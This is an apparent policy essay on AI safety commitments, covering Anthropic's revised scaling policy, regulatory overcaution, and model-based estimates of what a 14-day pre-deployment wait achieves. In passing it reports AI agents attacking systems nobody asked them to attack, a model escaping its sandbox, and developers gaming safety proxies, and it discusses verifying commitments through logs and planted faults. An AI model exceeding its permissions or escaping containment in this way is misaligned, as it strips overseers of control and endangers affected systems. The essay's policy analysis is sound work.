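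Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show the risk was low. But it couldn't show the risk was high either, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

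Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also relies on the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

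In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change, which he led. He argues that rigid promises can commit a company to the wrong action, because nobody can predict what AI will be like in a few years. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He worries that the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work.

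Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that people had relied on the commitment and that dropping it makes future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should never have published it and should be held accountable.

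Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that others will weaken their own commitments. But they point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in case rivals went ahead without similar safeguards. It also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger a costly pause. They conclude that honesty is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome its new risk reports, due every three to six months, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

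The old policy may have reduced risk before Anthropic changed it. Karnofsky believes that without a very similar policy, the company's models would be easier to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Both sources have an interest in the policy's reputation, but the timing makes it plausible that the policy had some influence on the other two companies.

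A weaker promise can reduce risk more than a strong one if the company is more likely to keep it. If a pause would reduce risk by 2 percentage points but the company has only a 10% chance of going through with it, the expected reduction is 0.2 points. A modest promise that would reduce risk by half a point and has an 80% chance of being kept gives an expected reduction of 0.4 points. The strong promise is worse still if legislators trust it and delay passing a law. However, a company can also pause without having promised to. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic did so in November 2026 with the general release of new advanced models.

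One warning sign is an exception for the pressure a company is most likely to face, such as a rival moving ahead. Another is when a company weakens a commitment shortly before it would apply. Frequent revision isn't necessarily bad, but outsiders need to check each change. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 2026.

Companies can make their promises more durable by stating from the start how those promises depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's new policy includes some commitments that apply only if the company is confident that other developers are doing the same. An outside body could decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and companies could agree to give several months' notice before weakening a promise. If competition is the main problem, a law that binds all the companies is a stronger remedy.

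### Excessive caution

Regulators have more reason to fear approving a dangerous drug than delaying a good one, because doctors can often identify the people a dangerous drug harmed. Patients who die because a good drug was delayed die of the disease they already had, and their families may never know that a treatment existed.

In 1962, American law began requiring proof that new drugs worked. Peltzman later found that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, though other changes may have contributed. A 1992 law instead sped up access to drugs by letting the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2005) estimated that this earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most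 about 56,000. This is good evidence that reviews had been too slow, but not that regulators should have approved drugs without them.

Caution can also prevent enormous harm. The same agency refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Estimates of the harm from delay can be too high. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the heart drug practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its manufacturer then withdrew it from general use because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes.

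The best argument for extra caution with AI is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a regulator can withdraw a bad drug. But if an AI system would prevent a tenth of the 170,000 deaths that Bostrom counts each day, delaying it would lead to 17,000 more deaths a day, and nobody could identify which deaths it would have prevented.

A temporary delay may also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who wants to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Officials might likewise postpone a launch each time the date arrives. If they are always fairly young and healthy, they will always have less to lose from waiting than old or sick people do.

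One sign of excessive caution is that a regulator almost never clears a model that a test has flagged, even when the test is known to give many false alarms. Another is that it records every harmful approval but not what people lose because of its delays. The regulator could publish an estimate of those losses and ask independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of rejected models. It could also allow limited use by people with the most to gain, as doctors can sometimes give unapproved drugs to dying patients.

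Relying on a proxy to speed up approval is riskier. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported a randomised trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. Of the roughly 750 patients in each group, 63 died on the drugs and 26 died on a placebo.

### Signs and repairs

| Failure | Visible sign | Repair |
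|---|---|---|
| Gaming the proxy | A score improves but other measures of the same danger don't | Use several tests, keep some secret and report how closely each one tracks capability |
| Risk compensation | Developers add a safeguard, then shorten tests or give AI more access | Limit the risky activity when the safeguard is introduced |
| Displacement | Developers outside the rule gain a larger share of chips, staff and training runs | Cover the activity wherever it happens, with inspections across borders |
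| Unilateralist's curse | One developer takes a step that others considered and rejected | Require a second, independent approval for irreversible steps, but not for warnings |
| Abandonment under pressure | A company weakens a commitment shortly before it would apply | State the exceptions in advance, let outsiders judge the thresholds and bind rivals by law |
| Excessive caution | The regulator rarely clears flagged models and doesn't record the cost of delay | Publish that cost, re-examine some rejections and allow limited use |

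## A full assessment of one rule: waiting before a new model is used to build the next

Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that this process had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. He also worried about a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His November essay proposed a waiting period as a legal "speed limit" and announced a shorter trial at Anthropic.

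### What the rule requires

| Part | Anthropic's trial | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A first step towards the speed limit | Prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding |
| Trigger | Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | A company has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Required action | Keep the model out of research on more capable models for 14 days | The same, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
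| Who is bound | Anthropic | Companies at or near the frontier |
| Changes and end | The wait may grow; no end date | An agency could lengthen the wait substantially; no end date |

Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The wait could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

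The promise doesn't specify when training ends. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then refine it for weeks or months, saving copies, or checkpoints, along the way. If the 14 days begin when pretraining finishes, they could be over before the model is good enough for researchers to want it. If they restart after every small change, the model could stay out of research for months.

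*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that solves much of this problem. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The proposal allows further training of the checkpoint during this period because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

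The trigger is also vague. Ten upgrades that each improve a model by 3% together improve it by 34%, but a company could say that none of them advanced the frontier. Under annawang's proposal, a new model would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait, so a series of small upgrades would eventually trigger a wait. The developer would judge this itself, but would face a penalty if it first said that a model wasn't covered and later found that it was.

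It is also unclear which research the promise covers, since many experiments make AI both safer and more capable. The promise doesn't require staff to test the model during the 14 days, so they could leave it unused, change nothing and still comply. In annawang's version, testing is the purpose of the wait.

California's SB 27 would require a waiting period from April 1, 2027, but leaves its length blank. The wait would begin when a developer last changed a model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues think this definition is good but may be too vague to enforce. They also point out that the bill would not require independent verification of developers' reports until October 2028.

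### How a wait becomes a delay

The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate what such waits would achieve. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as automating all coding. The model represents a feedback loop in which improved AI does more of the work of AI research, so the research speeds up and better AI arrives sooner. In the model, computing power grows on a fixed schedule, while AI gets better at choosing and judging experiments. To represent a waiting period, the forecasters have the simulated researchers use AI models that are a set number of days old.

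Lifland reports the median delay to two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, delays them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock, using the same model, found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days. Their result is consistent with Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it, because any fault in the model would affect both.

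A simple formula, much cruder than the simulations, shows why the delays differ from the waits. Suppose a company waits w days, and its research with the old model runs at a fraction s of the speed it would reach with the new one. The wait then costs

w × (1 − s) days of research

If the old model is 80% as useful as the new one, a 14-day wait sets research back by 2.8 days, or by 7 days if the old model is only half as useful. These delays add up over successive models because each late model delays the next. They also grow once AI does most of the research and each new model speeds it up a great deal. This helps explain why white-collar automation is delayed longer than automated research.

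Häggström did his own calculation, assuming that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, the delay to superintelligence is 37 days. If there are six generations, this means that researchers using older models during the waits would still make about 56% of the progress they would have made with the new ones.

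Lifland warns that the estimates are medians of wide distributions. The 60-to-90-day figures also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. A law that started in April and covered only major new models would achieve less.

The underlying model is sensitive to how quickly AI learns to judge research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant that separates the ability to improve a measured score from the ability to tell whether the score reflects anything useful. In this variant, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work by June 2027 if both abilities improve as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, but not until February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast. That 20-month difference is much larger than the delay from any of these waits. The predicted dates are therefore weak evidence, though the estimated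 delay from a wait may be somewhat more reliable.

### Why six weeks shrinks to a few days

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the main reason was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

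In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the six-week wait postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is shorter than the wait mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments, refining existing models and looking for better training methods. When pretraining starts, they can use what they have learned, which makes up for some of the lost time. The simple formula gives a delay of 2 to 3 days for a 42-day wait if research without the new model runs at 93% to 95% of its speed with the model. The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait applies to every frontier model.

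Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and its next model came out six weeks late, it would lose almost half of that lead. This is consistent with the simulations. A six-week delay can substantially weaken Anthropic's competitive position while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic and its rivals continue their research during the delay.

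Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is some reassurance, but dated plans and records of the company's chip use would be much better evidence.

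### How much safety the delay has to buy

A delay makes people safer only if they use the time to reduce the risk, and it may also postpone cures. Suppose advanced AI would end all deaths on the day it arrived. About 170,000 people die each day and 8.2 billion are alive, so a delay of d days costs 170,000 × d lives. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by

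170,000 × d ÷ 8.2 billion

This is about 0.002 percentage points for each day of delay. A 60-day delay would result in 10.2 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.12 percentage points. The table includes only people now alive.

| Rule | What it delays | Length of delay | Most lives lost | Break-even reduction in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 0.3 to 0.5 million | 0.004 to 0.006 |
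| 14-day wait | Automated AI research | 2 weeks | 2.4 million | 0.03 |
| 14-day wait | Automated white-collar work | 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.06 |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | 6.3 million | 0.08 |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automated AI research | 2 months | 10.2 million | 0.12 |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automated white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 18 to 26 million | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 |

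The rows for white-collar work and superintelligence are probably the most relevant, because an AI that automates AI research may not be able to cure diseases. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the 14-day wait has to remove about 0.6% of that risk to make up for a four-week delay, and about 3% to make up for the longest delay in the table. If the risk is only 2%, these shares rise to about 3% and 16%.

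Several assumptions make the break-even figures too high. No technology would end all deaths on the day it arrived, since researchers would have to test treatments and companies to manufacture them. If the technology prevented only half of all deaths, every break-even figure would fall by half. Counting future generations lowers the figures much further. On the assumptions used earlier, the break-even reduction in risk for a month's delay is less than 0.01 points if only humanity's survival matters.

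Other assumptions make the figures too low. In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, the same delay requires about three times as large a reduction, because the model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, while the true figure is about 0.76%. A delay also postpones improvements in the lives of people who survive it. If success would give people 1,400 years of life, each twice as good as a year now, and they discount future years at 3%, the break-even reduction for a 60-day delay rises from 0.12 to about 0.37 points.

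Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. Suppose that two extra years would halve a 10% risk and that every day contributed equally. A four-week delay would then reduce the risk by about 0.19 points, about three times the break-even figure of 0.06. If the starting risk were below about 3%, the same delay would not be worthwhile for people now alive.

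The result also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. If halving the risk takes ten years instead of two, a four-week wait reduces a 10% risk by only about 0.04 points, which is less than the break-even figure. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. On that view, a wait of a few weeks is valuable mainly if it makes a longer slowdown more likely.

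### What has to happen in the time gained

The wait could reduce risk by letting staff find a dangerous fault before a new model helps build its successor. For that to happen, they would have to find a fault they would otherwise have missed or found too late, then fix it or keep the model out of research. Any fix would also have to work in later models.

Suppose Anthropic trains six more frontier models, and each has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would eventually lead to extinction. The total risk is about 5.9%. To make up for a four-week delay, the waits would have to prevent about one in a hundred of these disasters. This seems achievable if staff test the models thoroughly. But if they run only the tests they would have run anyway, and would have acted on the results just as quickly, the waits prevent no disasters through testing.

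Fourteen days may also be too short. More capable models can have faults that appear only when they work on long tasks, use memory or cooperate in swarms, so annawang suggests starting with a wait of about ten days and possibly increasing it to 90. But if a company keeps a new model out of ordinary work for months, staff may learn less about how it behaves in practice.

The delay could also reduce risk by giving safety researchers more time before AI becomes much more powerful. Amodei thinks this time is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, because researchers can study deception and other dangerous behaviour in current models. But most of the extra weeks come late in the process, when each new model speeds up research more. They help only if companies still have safety staff and computing power available then.

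A company can strengthen its safety work without slowing its research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves computing power from customers to safety research, with most of the increase coming early. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower, without delaying new capabilities. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best reduced the risk by less than one further percentage point.

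These results come from a calibrated model, not measurements, and they depend on how much safety research achieves. But they suggest that how a company uses its staff and chips may matter more than the delay itself. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. If the company would have moved them without a waiting period, what they achieve shouldn't be counted as a benefit of the wait.

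### How rivals might respond

If only Anthropic waits, the world may be delayed by less than four weeks, because a rival two weeks behind could reach the same milestone first. Fewer people would then die waiting for cures, but safety researchers would also gain less time.

The rival might also be less careful. Suppose the 14-day wait reduces the risk by 0.19 points but has a 5% chance of letting a less careful company take the lead, which would add 2 points of risk. The net reduction is 0.09 points, still more than the 0.06 needed to justify the wait. Above a chance of about 7%, the wait is no longer worthwhile, and at 10% it slightly increases the risk. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a small chance of losing the lead could outweigh the benefit.

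There is some evidence that rivals are willing to slow down. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the essay, and the American government called it a hoax. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can pause training even when its rivals haven't agreed to do the same. The endorsements are weaker evidence because they didn't commit anyone to a waiting period.

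OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed a different rule based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until people were better able to understand and monitor AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a simple version would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing AI. Developers could game the measure, and it doesn't cover progress made after pretraining. The proposal could lead companies to agree on a common limit, or they could spend months defending different ones.

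A law that made every leading American company wait would mostly solve the problem of American rivals, but not of Chinese ones. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the law delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months and China didn't slow down at all, the companies would lose about 30% to 80% of that lead.

China would probably slow down somewhat. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies train on the answers of American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would give them less to copy. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research. But Parrack notes that the argument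 could fail if China pools its computing power when American companies can't, or if export controls on chips stop working.

A waiting period can also help rivals if it restricts only a company's own researchers. Under SB 27, a developer could sell access to its new model during the wait, so a competitor could use the model for AI research before the developer could. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes this kind of wait from a uniform one that also covers outside users. A uniform wait would remove the competitor's head start, but customers would have to wait too. Elifland and romeo think the best policy would combine a waiting period with a cap on research computing power, because the cap slows research immediately while the wait has more effect later.

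### What to look for over the next year

The 14-day trial seems worthwhile for anyone who thinks the risk is around 10%, provided staff use the time for new tests and Anthropic is unlikely to lose its lead to a less careful company. A 60-to-90-day legal wait has the advantage of binding all the leading American companies, but to be worthwhile it would have to reduce the risk several times as much. Observations during 2027 could test the steps both depend on.

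| What to observe | Sign that the rule is working | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Which models wait | An outside evaluator confirms the start date for every major new model | Anthropic decides that large improvements don't advance the frontier |
| Use of new models | Logs show only safety and security work during the wait | Staff or contractors use the models for capabilities research under another name |
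| Test results | Staff find serious faults and fix them before the models join research | The waits never change what anyone does |
| Speed of research | Research is measurably slower with the older model | The slowdown is too small to measure |
| Safety work | Safety teams complete work they would otherwise have done later or not at all | Staff move back to capabilities research |
| Other American companies | They adopt similar waits or support a common law | They speed up, or take over research that Anthropic postponed |
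| Chinese companies | The gap between Chinese and American models stays about the same | The gap closes faster than it did before the waits |
| Length of the wait | Anthropic extends it when tests reveal a problem | Anthropic shortens or drops it when a rival moves ahead |

Outsiders could check several of these signs. Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators from outside organisations access similar to that of employees. In September, Amodei called such access the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. The job logs that Larsen and Dean propose would record which model each internal job used, so they could also help verify waiting periods. An evaluator could search the logs for jobs that used a new model in its first 14 days, then read a random sample of those that staff had labelled as safety work.

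The number of faults staff find will be hard to interpret, because Anthropic may train only a handful of frontier models in a year. If six waits reveal no serious faults, the chance that any given wait reveals one could still be as high as 39%, using the same 95% confidence limit as the rule of three. Evaluators could learn more by planting faults in test models and measuring how many staff find within 14 days. If staff find most of them in the first week, a longer wait would add little. If they usually need 40 days to find faults that appear only in long tasks or swarms, Anthropic would have good reason to extend the wait.
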